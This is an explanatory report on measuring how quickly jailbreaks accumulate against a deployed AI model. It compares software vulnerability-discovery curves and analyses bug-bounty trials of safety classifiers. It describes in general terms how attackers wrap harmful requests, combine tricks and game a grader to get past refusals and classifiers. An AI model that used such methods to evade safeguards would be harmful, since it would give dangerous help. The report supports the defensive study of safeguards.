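# How quickly new jailbreaks accumulate against an unchanged AI model after release

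## What is being counted, and what stays frozen

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn during training to refuse requests their developers consider dangerous, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from a Washington think tank, describes the usual way around that training, in which the attacker surrounds the forbidden request with additional text and the model answers a question it would otherwise have refused. In ChatGPT's early days, one such text worked with almost any request.

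Before releasing a model, developers pay people to look for jailbreaks, an exercise known as red-teaming, and they often publish the results. Those results describe what one group of testers managed in a certain number of hours with the tricks known at the time. After release, the search continues with far more people. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that this alone can make safeguards less effective. The new searchers need not be dangerous themselves, since they may share what they find with someone who is.

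Clymer and colleagues also sketch the argument a developer would need to call a model's safeguards adequate. It includes a forecast that estimated risk will stay under a threshold for the next month, because their hypothetical developer allows itself a month to react. That forecast requires some idea of how fast new jailbreaks appear, since they can make the results of a test at release out of date. The evidence on that rate is hard to interpret without first settling what counts as a new jailbreak and which parts of the system stayed the same while people were looking for it.

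### What an attacker has to get past

Trained refusal is the innermost layer. It is in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds to a prompt.

Safeguard classifiers are smaller AI systems that read the requests sent to a model and its replies, and block those they judge harmful. Early designs checked the request and the reply separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a later design from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which the classifier reads each reply together with the request that prompted it. A reply can look harmless until one knows what the user asked for. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that, to save computation, a very lightweight check on the model's internal activity screens all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go on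 to the more powerful classifier.

Account monitoring works more slowly. In the scheme Clymer and colleagues describe, a user who keeps sending suspicious requests first gets a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder to come back under a new name. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists similar defences for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026: training, classifiers, and later analysis of misuse patterns.

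So an attacker usually has to beat the training and the classifier in the same exchange, then avoid a ban long enough to use the jailbreak. This applies to hosted models, which users reach only through the developer's servers. Davies observes in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, that anyone who can directly manipulate the weights can remove the guardrails.

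### Frozen model, frozen system

A frozen model is one whose weights do not change after release, even if the filters around it do. A frozen system is a frozen model whose filters, instructions and monitoring also stay unchanged. People often confuse the two, and the difference is large for hosted models. *Model IDs and versioning*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, states that each model name refers to one fixed set of weights, but that the components around the weights, including safety classifiers, can change over time.

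Suppose a company releases a model and never changes its weights, but retrains the classifier in front of it every Friday. On the first Tuesday, someone finds a prompt that gets through. On Friday the company adds that prompt to the classifier's training data, and it stops working. The following Wednesday, someone finds another. That evening, three people count jailbreaks against the same frozen model. One tries both prompts on the live service and gets one success. Another has kept a log since release and counts two. The third, an employee, runs both prompts without the classifier and may well see both succeed.

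Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, study a similar arrangement, with a fixed model and a detector that they retrain weekly. They chose it because retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so a quick repair has to go into the classifier. Fable 5 shows how much can change around a model in two months. It launched on 9 June 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had decided to make one of its safeguards visible to users. By the end of June, the company had trained a new cybersecurity classifier in response to a reported jailbreak. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it. The August update was meant to stop the classifier from blocking harmless questions, so a change to a system need not make it harder to attack.

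In a frozen system, working attacks only accumulate, because a prompt that worked in March should still work in June, apart from randomness in the model's replies. Once the filters change, the number of attacks ever found differs from the number that still work, and a study has to report both to show the attackers' progress and the defender's.

### The discovery curve and its three axes

The discovery curve shows the cumulative number of distinct working attacks known as a function of time or effort since release. Its slope is the discovery rate. The horizontal axis can be days since release, hours of attackers' work, or queries sent to the model, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. The invented figures below describe a model that draws many curious people at launch and, later, a few specialists with automated tools.

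| Month | New attacks | Attacker-hours | Queries | Attacks per 100 hours | Attacks per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 500 | 200,000 | 1.0 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 5 | 250 | 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.0125 |

By the calendar, discovery halves after the first month and then holds steady. Per hour of work it doubles every month, as though the safeguards were crumbling. Per query it falls to an eighth of where it began, as though they were getting stronger. The safeguards in this example never changed. What changed was who was attacking and with what tools, and a simple identity shows where that enters:

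attacks per day = attacks per attacker-hour × attacker-hours per day

The first term on the right depends on the safeguards and on the attackers' skill. The second depends on how many people are trying. A calendar rate is the product of the two, so a month with few new jailbreaks may reflect strong safeguards or few people trying.

Cunningham and colleagues tested two classifier systems that had nearly the same rate of serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries (0.00885 and 0.00878), but attackers needed fewer hours on average to find one in the second system.

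Each axis suits a different purpose. Somebody scheduling patches or new tests needs calendar days. Hours better measure the effort an attack takes a human attacker, and queries make more sense for automated attacks, which can run unattended. All three measurements are imperfect. Attackers often report their own hours, and query totals can include people who were not attacking, so Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused.

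The discovery curve is easy to confuse with the "safeguard evasion cost" curve of Clymer and colleagues, which plots the number of harmful requests an attacker gets answered against the time that attacker has spent evading safeguards. A single jailbreak that works on every request adds only one to the discovery curve, but it makes the evasion curve jump, because an attacker who got no answers for hours can suddenly get every request answered.

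### When two prompts are one attack

Piet and colleagues split a malicious prompt into an exploit, the text that defeats the safeguards, and a payload, the harmful request it carries. Two prompts with the same exploit and different payloads therefore count as one attack used twice. One part of their dataset contains 3,000 jailbreak prompts built from 76 unique exploits, so counting prompts there would overstate the number of attacks almost fortyfold.

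People also reword, translate and combine exploits. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) treats jailbreaks as reusable templates, and some of its 28 jailbreaks combine several strategies. A combination of three old tricks is surely a new attack to a defender whose filters stop each trick alone but not all three together, though it may not be new to a historian of jailbreak techniques.

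Software security has faced the same question for decades. The CVE Program runs the international register of publicly disclosed software flaws. In its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), it tells the organisations that number these flaws to give separate entries to those that are "Independently Fixable" and, when in doubt, to assign only one. Applied to jailbreaks, this rule would make two attacks distinct if a fix for one leaves the other working. It is probably the most useful rule available, but it makes the count depend on the fix. If an attack has forty rewordings, a filter that matches only the original wording leaves them all working, and each looks like a separate attack. A classifier that has learned the general pattern may stop all forty, and they would then count as one attack.

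The CVE register is not much help in counting jailbreaks. Under the CVE Program's rules, getting past "inherently imperfect detection" does not normally qualify as a vulnerability, and most ways of fooling a classifier fit that description. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers for flaws in its own products, but it excludes jailbreaks from that policy and directs reports of them to other channels. Many developers do not formally accept jailbreak reports at all. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) put acceptance of jailbreaks at 27%, against 90% for traditional vulnerabilities. Many working attacks are presumably never recorded.

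A coarser option is to count families of technique. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the adversarial dialogues from a red-teaming contest into seven families, one of which accounted for 51% of the dialogues. A discovery curve that counts these families cannot rise above seven, so it would flatten soon after release however many new prompts people were finding.

Even after the unit of counting is settled, a count can rise for three largely unrelated reasons. Somebody may invent a technique, somebody may carry one over from an older model, or a known technique may spread to more users. Davies's team carried one over when a public attack it already knew defeated a new model in about ten minutes. Only invention shows that attackers are learning something new. A carried-over attack was already available on the day of release, so it belongs at the start of the curve even if the first report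 arrives three weeks later. Spread adds no new attacks but can add a great deal of harm, so CNAS proposes to judge how widely a jailbreak has spread separately from how many requests it works on.

Archives make it hard to separate when a jailbreak was invented from when it spread. Piet and colleagues used saved copies of a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and they dated each jailbreak to the day its net votes peaked. That is sensible for simulating what ordinary users would have tried on a given day, but it dates every discovery too late, by however long the prompt took to become popular.

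### Three classes of success

The loosest class is any forbidden output, which is anything the developer meant the model to withhold, even if the model produces it only once. Examples include an insult or a mildly improper story. Graders disagree about many such cases, which is one reason *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) judged every apparent success a second time. Many of the cases are also harmless. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some probably innocent requests as a safety margin, and it calls a jailbreak "minor" if it gets only those requests, or the ambiguous ones just beyond them, past the classifiers.

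A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to give real help with something dangerous, but only for one request or a small group of requests. An attacker who needs twenty answers to complete a project may have to find many such jailbreaks.

A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works across most or all harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. Davies compares it to a recipe that a user can follow repeatedly to get accurate, harmful information. The most important class here is universal jailbreaks in heavily defended domains, where the developer has built classifiers specifically to prevent them.

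Sources define "universal" jailbreaks differently. CNAS uses the term for wrappers that work on many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. Clymer and colleagues require an automatic procedure that turns any question into a prompt the model answers as fully as it would without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues require success on a majority of the target questions in a domain, but they also report separately whether any attack answered all eight of their test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. An attack that answers six of the eight is universal by their definition but fails the stricter test. They label any attack that answers more than five a "high-risk vulnerability".

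Mixing the classes would ruin any estimate of a rate. Davies reports that, on one model, the team needed about five hours to break the safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes to break those on other harmful categories. A developer can therefore publish accurate test results that make a new model look very robust, even if people on social media post real examples of its toxic replies soon after launch.

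## How software vulnerabilities accumulate after release

Public jailbreaks are only a few years old, but security researchers have kept dated records of software flaws for decades. Much as with an AI model, a company releases a program that contains an unknown number of exploitable mistakes, or vulnerabilities, and strangers spend years looking for them. Several researchers have fitted curves to the records, hoping to forecast how many vulnerabilities would be found next or how many were left. These are discovery curves as defined above, with vulnerabilities in place of jailbreaks.

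### Three models of discovery

Let Ω(t) be the number of vulnerabilities known t months after release. The simplest model is a straight line:

Ω(t) = At + B

In the linear model, people find A new vulnerabilities every month, indefinitely. The constant B is where the line starts, which can be above zero if some flaws were already known at release, or below zero if the search started late. This assumes that past finds do not make the next one harder, which is reasonable if there are far more flaws than anyone has found so far.

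The exponential model assumes a limited supply:

Ω(t) = N(1 − e^(−kt))

In one model, a program has N vulnerabilities, and each hidden one has the same small chance, roughly k, of being found in the next month. The discovery rate is k times the number still hidden, so it is highest at release and falls from then on. Engineers used this model for ordinary bugs long before anyone applied it to security.

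Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya proposed a logistic model, which has the shape of a stretched S:

Ω(t) = B/(BCe^(−ABt) + 1)

Here B is the total number of vulnerabilities that people will ever find, A sets the speed, and C sets the starting point. In *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Nguyen and Massacci (2012) explain that people find few vulnerabilities while they are still learning the software, find them quickly once they know it well, and lose interest when it goes out of date. The Register (2006), in an article on S-shaped curves, noted that the start is also slow because few people have installed a new program.

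Differentiating the formula gives a discovery rate of AΩ(B − Ω), which grows with both the number of vulnerabilities already found (Ω) and the number left to find (B − Ω). The rate rises until half the vulnerabilities have been found, then falls because fewer remain. This does not quite match the reasoning behind the formula, in which the curve flattens because researchers lose interest. A flat curve could mean either that few vulnerabilities remain or that researchers have lost interest.

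Nguyen and Massacci (2013), in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, fitted a logistic curve to the first 30 months of Firefox 3.0 and got A = 0.001, B = 183 and C = 0.078. With those values, the curve starts at about 12 vulnerabilities, rises fastest in the fifteenth month, at a little over eight a month, and reaches about 173 of its eventual 183 by month 30.

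### Why early data fit almost anything

Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities and their discovery follows the exponential model exactly, with a half-life of 36 months. Then k is ln 2/36, or about 0.019 a month, and the expected number of finds is about 21 in the first year, 16 in the second and 13 in the third. Chance alone would typically move a yearly count of this size up or down by about four, so in roughly one case in four, the second year would have at least as many finds as the first.

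The exponential curve is nearly straight over the first year. A line from zero to the expected total at month 12 differs from the curve by at most about 0.6 vulnerabilities. Extended to ten years, the same line reaches 206 vulnerabilities, while the curve reaches 90 and the program had only 100 to begin with. An early record can therefore support a decent forecast for the next few months and still be useless for estimating how many flaws remain.

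### Eight models and thirty browser releases

Most of these models were tested by their own inventors, usually on one data set. Nguyen and Massacci ran an independent test on 30 major releases of four browsers: 12 of Chrome, eight of Firefox, and five each of Internet Explorer and Safari. They counted vulnerabilities under several definitions, because the count can depend heavily on the source. One group of flaws in Firefox 13 had a single entry in Mozilla's security advisories but three in the US National Vulnerability Database.

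Starting six months after each release, the researchers refitted all eight models with each new month of data, which produced 32,504 curves. They called a fit good if its p-value on a standard statistical test was at least 0.80, and bad if it was below 0.05. Anything in between counted as half a good fit. They rejected a model if its average score fell below 0.5. To test forecasts, they fitted each curve to the data up to a given month and scored it on the months that followed.

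| Model | Formula for Ω(t) | Result on browsers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | At + B | Best in months 1–12 |
| Alhazmi-Malaiya logistic | B/(BCe^(−ABt) + 1) | Best in months 13–36 |
| Exponential | N(1 − e^(−kt)) | Possibly adequate in months 1–12 |
| Logarithmic | β₀ ln(1 + β₁t) | Possibly adequate in months 1–12 |
| Weibull | γ(1 − e^(−(t/β)^α)) | Possibly adequate in months 13–36 |
| Folded normal | Running total of a bell curve folded at zero | Possibly adequate in months 13–36 |
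| Quadratic | At²/2 + Bt | Rejected |
| Thermodynamic | (k/γ) ln(t) + C | Rejected |

The thermodynamic model has a discovery rate proportional to 1/t, so it assumes a steep slowdown from the start. Vulnerability discovery in browsers did not slow this way. The quadratic model's failure is more surprising, since it is almost a straight line when A is small enough. But it has to pass through zero on release day, while the linear model can start elsewhere because of B, which may explain some of the linear model's advantage.

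Nguyen and Massacci explain the linear model's success by saying that discovery is linear while a browser is young. The example above suggests why discovery would look linear even if the supply of vulnerabilities were limited. The linear model probably also does well because it has only two parameters to estimate, while a three-parameter curve is easy to misjudge from six or ten monthly totals. After the first year, the bends in the curve become visible and the logistic model does better.

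Forecasts quickly became unreliable as they extended further ahead. For a young release, several models could forecast three months ahead, but only the linear model was adequate at six months, and it was borderline at twelve. No model could forecast 24 months ahead for a release of any age. All the models also fitted poorly once a release was more than about four years old, when the data are unusual. By then, for instance, nobody was still looking for flaws in Firefox 2.0, and new ones were found only as a by-product of work on later versions.

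This test is easy to pass. A high p-value shows only that the data do not contradict a curve. The test also assumes that the monthly figures are independent, but each cumulative total contains all the earlier ones. The scores are probably better for ranking the models than for confirming that any of them is correct.

Another problem is that many of the older studies treated all versions of a program as one product. Each version of Firefox could differ from the one before in 30% or more of its code. When Nguyen and Massacci plotted versions 1.0 and 1.5 together, the combined curve had a trend that neither version had alone.

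Suppose a company releases a new version of its software every six months, and each version yields 20 vulnerabilities in its first six months, 10 in the next six and none after that. The combined count for all versions would be 20 in the first half-year and 30 in every later one for as long as the releases continue. The supply would look endless, even though no new vulnerabilities are found in any version after its first year. A count of "ChatGPT jailbreaks" that ignored which model was running at the time would be misleading in the same way.

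### Does the supply run down?

Whether vulnerabilities become scarcer matters for policy, because publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, fixing one barely reduces it, and attackers would probably never have found that one anyway. Rescorla made this argument in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), using a US government index of vulnerabilities.

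Rescorla tracked one release of each of four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a statistically significant decline in vulnerability discoveries with either a linear or an exponential fit, and the exponential fit failed for Windows. Rescorla also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

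Rescorla then analysed all 1,391 dated vulnerabilities together. This exaggerates any decline, because newer programs have not existed long enough to contain old flaws. Even so, the fitted curve had a half-life of about 2.8 years. (The paper gives 2.5 in one place and 3.5 in another.) Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

That is weaker than showing that the rate is constant. The FreeBSD record contained 39 vulnerabilities over about three years, too small a sample to show the decline in the worked example. Windows NT is better evidence, with 111 vulnerabilities over nearly seven years. A three-year half-life would have put about 76 of them in the first half of that period and 35 in the second, a difference that would be easy to see. Either the supply of vulnerabilities was running down more slowly than that, or an increase in the number of people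 searching hid the decline. Rescorla had no measure of search effort.

Ozment replied with cleaner data in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005). The developers of OpenBSD, a free, security-focused operating system, publish every change to its source code, so Ozment could trace each vulnerability back to the day someone wrote it. Of 44 vulnerabilities initially identified in the 30 months after version 2.2 came out, 39 were already in that version. Ozment tried 17 models. Two fitted the data, and both implied that undiscovered vulnerabilities were running out. One estimated that about 11 remained and the other about 4, with an upper limit of 18. Ozment added that models without any depletion might also fit the data.

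Later discoveries far exceeded those estimates. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) followed version 2.3, which came out less than six months after 2.2, for seven and a half years. It lists 27 vulnerabilities from the original code found by the middle of 2000, about when Ozment's earlier data ended, and another 60 found after that. The comparison is rough because version 2.3 is not identical to 2.2 and its developers had changed how they included the graphical interface. Still, 60 is far more than 4 or 11, so a curve that seems to be levelling off can evidently pick up again.

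Over the longer record, however, reports of vulnerabilities from the original code did fall, from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The one model that passed Ozment and Schechter's tests estimated a rate of about one vulnerability every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. In this logarithmic model, discovery keeps slowing down but never stops. Exponential models did not fit. The decline took six years to become statistically significant, and half of the vulnerabilities they counted took more than 2.6 years to surface.

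In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. In both programs, the number of vulnerabilities per line of code mostly fell from version to version, although new code was not reliably safer than old code. Part of that fall may be because people have had the least time to find flaws in the latest versions. The median vulnerability lasted 477 days in OpenBSD and 308 in Firefox, and a tenth of OpenBSD's lasted more than seven years.

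The supply of vulnerabilities does shrink over many years in at least one carefully maintained system, though Rescorla's constant rate still describes the first year or two fairly well. Both conclusions are somewhat uncertain without a measure of effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of vulnerability fixes in Mozilla's software and in the web server Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them.

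### The quiet period after release

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found that vulnerability reports for real software tend to start more slowly than an exponential curve, which is steepest on the first day. The study examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs and compared the time from release to the first publicly reported vulnerability with the time from the first report to the second.

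The median release went 110 days before its first report. In 62% of releases, this first wait was longer than the second. That would happen half the time if reports arrived at a constant average rate, so releases do tend to start with a quiet period, though a modest one. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54 overall and 1.8 for major releases, compared with 1 under a constant rate. A linear model can fit a slow start if B is negative, which may be why it still performed well on young browsers.

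Clark and colleagues found that in 77% of cases, the first vulnerability discovered in a new release also affected earlier versions of the program, where it had gone unnoticed, sometimes for years. The quiet period before that discovery was relatively shorter when the flaw was in old code than when it was in new code. They concluded that early discovery depends mainly on how familiar attackers are with a program, and less on the quality of the code. Reused code gives attackers a head start because they have already studied it.

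They also suggest that the first discovery may lead to others. It can reveal a kind of mistake that the programmers made elsewhere, give people a tool they can reuse, or show people that the program is weak. Their data cannot separate these effects from the effect of growth in the number of users.

About a fifth of the first vulnerabilities were already public when the new version came out. Once Clark and colleagues allowed for these, the median quiet period fell to 83 days and the ratio fell to 1.0, meaning the initial wait was no longer than the next one.

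### Secret finds and repeated finds

Almost all of these records date a vulnerability by its public report or its repair, but someone may have found it years earlier and kept quiet. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, studied a private collection of exploits, or working attacks, for vulnerabilities that were not public when discovered. They examined how long such a vulnerability stays secret and how often someone else finds the same one.

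The exploits in the study stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, CyberScoop reported. Outsiders had found 0.87% of a given stockpile after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. Ablon cautions that the results apply only to similar collections, and that the study compares private finds with public ones. That comparison would miss an exploit that two governments both kept secret. Collectors also presumably prefer exploits they expect to last.

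Ozment measured something similar for Microsoft, whose security bulletins name the people who reported each vulnerability. Between 2002 and 2004, Ozment could confirm that at least two people had independently reported 14 of the 182 credited vulnerabilities, or 7.7%, before Microsoft released a fix. That usually took less than three months, but more than two years in one case. This is almost nine times the RAND rate over a comparable period. Ozment's figure may also be an undercount, because Microsoft did not necessarily credit everyone.

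The gap is understandable. People looking for flaws in Windows use similar tools on the same famous product, and when someone publishes a new type of flaw, others look for more examples of it. The RAND collection contains flaws found by specialists, most of which others had not found.

These figures are also relevant to the argument about supply. If people found vulnerabilities in random order, outsiders would find the same share of a secret stockpile each year as of the whole supply. The RAND rate would then imply a half-life of about 12 years, and the Microsoft rate, assuming a typical window of three months, would imply about two. The order is certainly not random, so neither estimate is very reliable, but the difference shows how much an estimate can depend on whose finds one counts.

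### How far the analogy with jailbreaks holds

These methods suit a frozen model better than they suit software in one respect. Ozment points out that reliability models assume the product stays the same apart from repairs. Programs rarely stay the same, and by the end of Ozment and Schechter's study, 39% of OpenBSD's code was new or altered. A frozen model's weights do not change, though a hosted model fully meets the assumption only if the whole system is frozen.

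In both fields, the number of flaws found depends partly on how hard people look. The developer of a hosted model can account for this by plotting discoveries against queries, whereas the OpenBSD researchers did not know how many people were reading the code.

A straight line probably works for jailbreaks too. It requires only that people have found a small share of the possible jailbreaks and that they keep searching at about the same pace. The first condition is plausible for prompts in ordinary language, which people can vary endlessly. The second will fail whenever many people start testing a new model at launch or someone automates the search. If effort stays steady, a developer that needs a forecast for the next month, as in the safety argument of Clymer and colleagues, could reasonably extend a line through its recent finds. Extending the line to next year would be a mistake, even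 for browser vulnerabilities.

The total, N or B in the formulas, is much harder to apply to jailbreaks. A vulnerability is usually a specific error in specific lines of code, so someone can find it, correct it and check that it has gone. A jailbreak exploits the way a model responds to a whole range of inputs, so it has no such location. A fitted N would also depend on the counting rule. In the data of Piet and colleagues, the choice between counting prompts and counting exploits changes the count almost fortyfold. The problem is milder in software, where the counts differ by a factor of three in the Firefox 13 entries.

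The exponential model also assumes that each find is independent of the others. This was a problem for Ozment and Schechter's OpenBSD data because people often reported several related flaws at once, so they merged closely related reports made only days apart. The problem is worse with jailbreaks because people build new attacks from old ones. Someone who knows ten tricks can try 45 pairs of them. The logistic model, in which finds speed up later finds, may therefore describe the early months of jailbreak discovery better than it describes the discovery of flaws in a browser. But fitting it requires estimating B, the total, from data that contain little information about it.

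Transfer between models changes the start of the curve. Software flaws carry over when versions share code, which is why a fifth of first vulnerabilities were already public on release day. Jailbreaks can carry over between models that share no code or weights, as the public attack that Davies's team reused did. In the linear model, this transfer makes B positive, whereas the quiet period makes it negative.

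The reasons for the quiet period are also weaker for chatbots. A person can talk to a new chatbot in the same language as the last one, so they have little to learn before the first attempt. An unfamiliar type of classifier might bring back some of the delay, but that is a guess that can't be checked against the software data.

Because jailbreaks can transfer between models, pooling counts across models is appealing, but it would record the same jailbreak several times. Independent rediscovery is probably more common for jailbreaks than for software vulnerabilities, because so many people start from the same public examples. Ozment attributes repeated finds in software to people using similar tools in the same places, and this explanation applies at least as strongly to jailbreaks.

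The last difference is that a jailbreak may work only some of the time. Some software exploits are unreliable too, but the underlying error is either in the code or not. A model's replies are partly random, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If an attack works on one attempt in twenty, a tester who tries it once will miss it 95% of the time. The tester would need 14 independent attempts to have an even chance of seeing it work, and 45 to have a 90% chance. Testers who repeat every prompt fifty times will therefore record more attacks than testers who try each one once, even on the same unchanged model.

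## Bug bounties and expert testing: attacks found per hour and per query

Rescorla had no measure of how much effort people put into searching for software flaws. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report, make that effort easier to measure for jailbreaks, because the company running one can count the queries and reasonably estimate the hours spent. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic, and nearly all concern requests about weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, the areas where developers have made safeguards strongest.

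### The prototype and the public demonstration

Anthropic's first large trial tested a prototype that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic invited 405 people, chosen from 800 applicants, to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was guarded by one classifier that read requests and another that read replies. A language model generated the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of what they should allow and block. Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the ten it got answered.

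The researchers counted 183 people as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months, participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. The 90% interval for the hours is 3,242 to 7,417, which is presumably why Anthropic gave the more cautious figure of "over 3,000". No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. On that basis, Anthropic announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

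Nine reports got substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions, so they would count as universal under the less strict majority rule of Cunningham and colleagues. By that count, participants found one universal jailbreak for about every 520 hours.

The looser count probably makes the attackers look more successful than they were, though. A language model graded the replies by awarding points for each expected piece of information, and Sharma and colleagues found that the best-scoring reports mostly exploited this grader. Some participants reworded the questions until they were close to harmless, while others drew out very long replies that earned points through their length. The scores therefore overstate how much these replies would have helped someone trying to build a weapon.

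The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter that refuses so many requests will block many jailbreaks without identifying them as jailbreaks.

Anthropic then widened the list of harmless topics, adjusted the thresholds and trained new classifiers from a smaller model. The new design raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its classifiers, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic did not specify in the announcement which classifiers were running, but in a later summary it attributed both the low refusal rate and the result of the challenge to the same first generation of classifiers.

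| | Prototype trial | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | Refusals up 0.38 points (updated design) |
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 who passed at least one question, of 13,960 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Feedback | One retry, after hearing which answers passed | Automated grader available throughout |
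| Answered every question | Nobody | Four entrants, one with a universal jailbreak |

Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week-long demonstration, despite heavy public attack. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged the team's jailbreak universal. It called another entrant's jailbreak borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer and rework the prompt for several questions. The other two entrants needed more than one method to get all eight answers.

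If successes had arrived at a constant average rate all week, the chance of all four landing in the last two days would have been less than 1%. Ordinary factors could explain the bunching. Many people probably started at about the same time and had the same eight levels to work through. Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, $10,000 for the first person to finish and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The five quiet days resemble the quiet period in software, but they may only show how long the job takes. Either way, a developer looking at the curve on the fifth evening would have seen a flat line, with no warning of the four successes in the next two days.

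The rate of discovery also depends on whose hours are counted. The usual figures for the demonstration (339 people, 300,000 chats and 3,700 hours) leave out everyone who failed the first question. Including them brings the totals to 13,960 people, more than 800,000 chats and more than 10,000 hours. The demonstration therefore produced one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours if only people who passed the first question are counted, or one per 10,000 hours or more if everyone is. The smaller total is better for studying skilled attackers, but it selects people by their success, which raises the rate. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this in their own trials by selecting users with many refusals, though that filter might miss an exceptionally good attacker whom the classifiers rarely stopped.

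The two trials don't establish whether the updated classifiers were weaker than the prototype. They may have been, given how much less they refused. But the demonstration also had a narrower subject, fewer questions, far more participants and a grader that told people when they were getting close, and these differences could also explain the results.

### Four classifier systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues ran more uniform bounties on four systems. The "last-generation" system used separate classifiers for requests and replies, like the prototype. The other three used the later design, which evaluates requests and replies together. The exchange classifier applied this design to all traffic, the two-stage cascade added a first-stage classifier that needed less compute, and the production-grade system replaced that first stage with a check on the model's internal activity.

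Participants again had eight questions about weapons, and a language model graded the replies much as in the prototype trial. As before, a "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets passing replies to at least six of the eight questions. A reply passes if it has at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | Finders' reported hours | Passed all eight |
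|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 27 on average, for the four that passed all eight | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 100, for the one that passed all eight | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 33 on average, for all five | 0 |
| Production-grade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 30 | 0 |

The figures in the hours column are not directly comparable. The 100 hours are for a single attack that passed all eight questions, while the 33 hours are an average over attacks that each missed at least one. The column therefore doesn't establish that the exchange classifier tripled the work or that the cascade then lost most of the gain. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the production-grade system's 30 hours was the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. Someone must therefore have found the exchange classifier's other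 vulnerability in less than 30 hours, which puts the average for its two vulnerabilities below 65 hours.

There is a larger gap between the time a successful attacker spends and the time all participants spend. The person who broke the production-grade system reported 30 hours of work, so one capable and lucky attacker might need about that long. All participants combined spent about 1,736 hours, most of which produced nothing. The discovery rate used here counts everyone's effort, which makes it one high-risk vulnerability per 1,736 hours.

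Cunningham and colleagues do not give total hours for the other three systems, but their query counts allow a rough estimate. Participants sent about 114 queries an hour in the production-grade trial and about 81 in the February 2025 demonstration. At 100 queries an hour, testers found one high-risk vulnerability per 530 hours in the last-generation system, and one per 1,100 hours or so in each of the exchange classifier and the cascade. The first figure is close to the 520 hours for the prototype's nine best reports, but the match is partly luck because the questions and passing marks differed.

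The rate per query fell by a factor of 3.7 from the oldest system to the newest. That is a real improvement if it holds up, but it depends on a single successful attack on the production-grade system. A second would have cut the factor to about 1.9.

The researchers also changed the rules before testing the cascade. They replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their marking schemes, to practise on. They raised the top prize to $35,000 and cut the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions. Better preparation would tend to increase the number of vulnerabilities found, while smaller rewards for partial success would tend to reduce the number reported, perhaps including some that worked on six questions but not all eight. The guarded models also differed, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifiers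 provide most of the protection.

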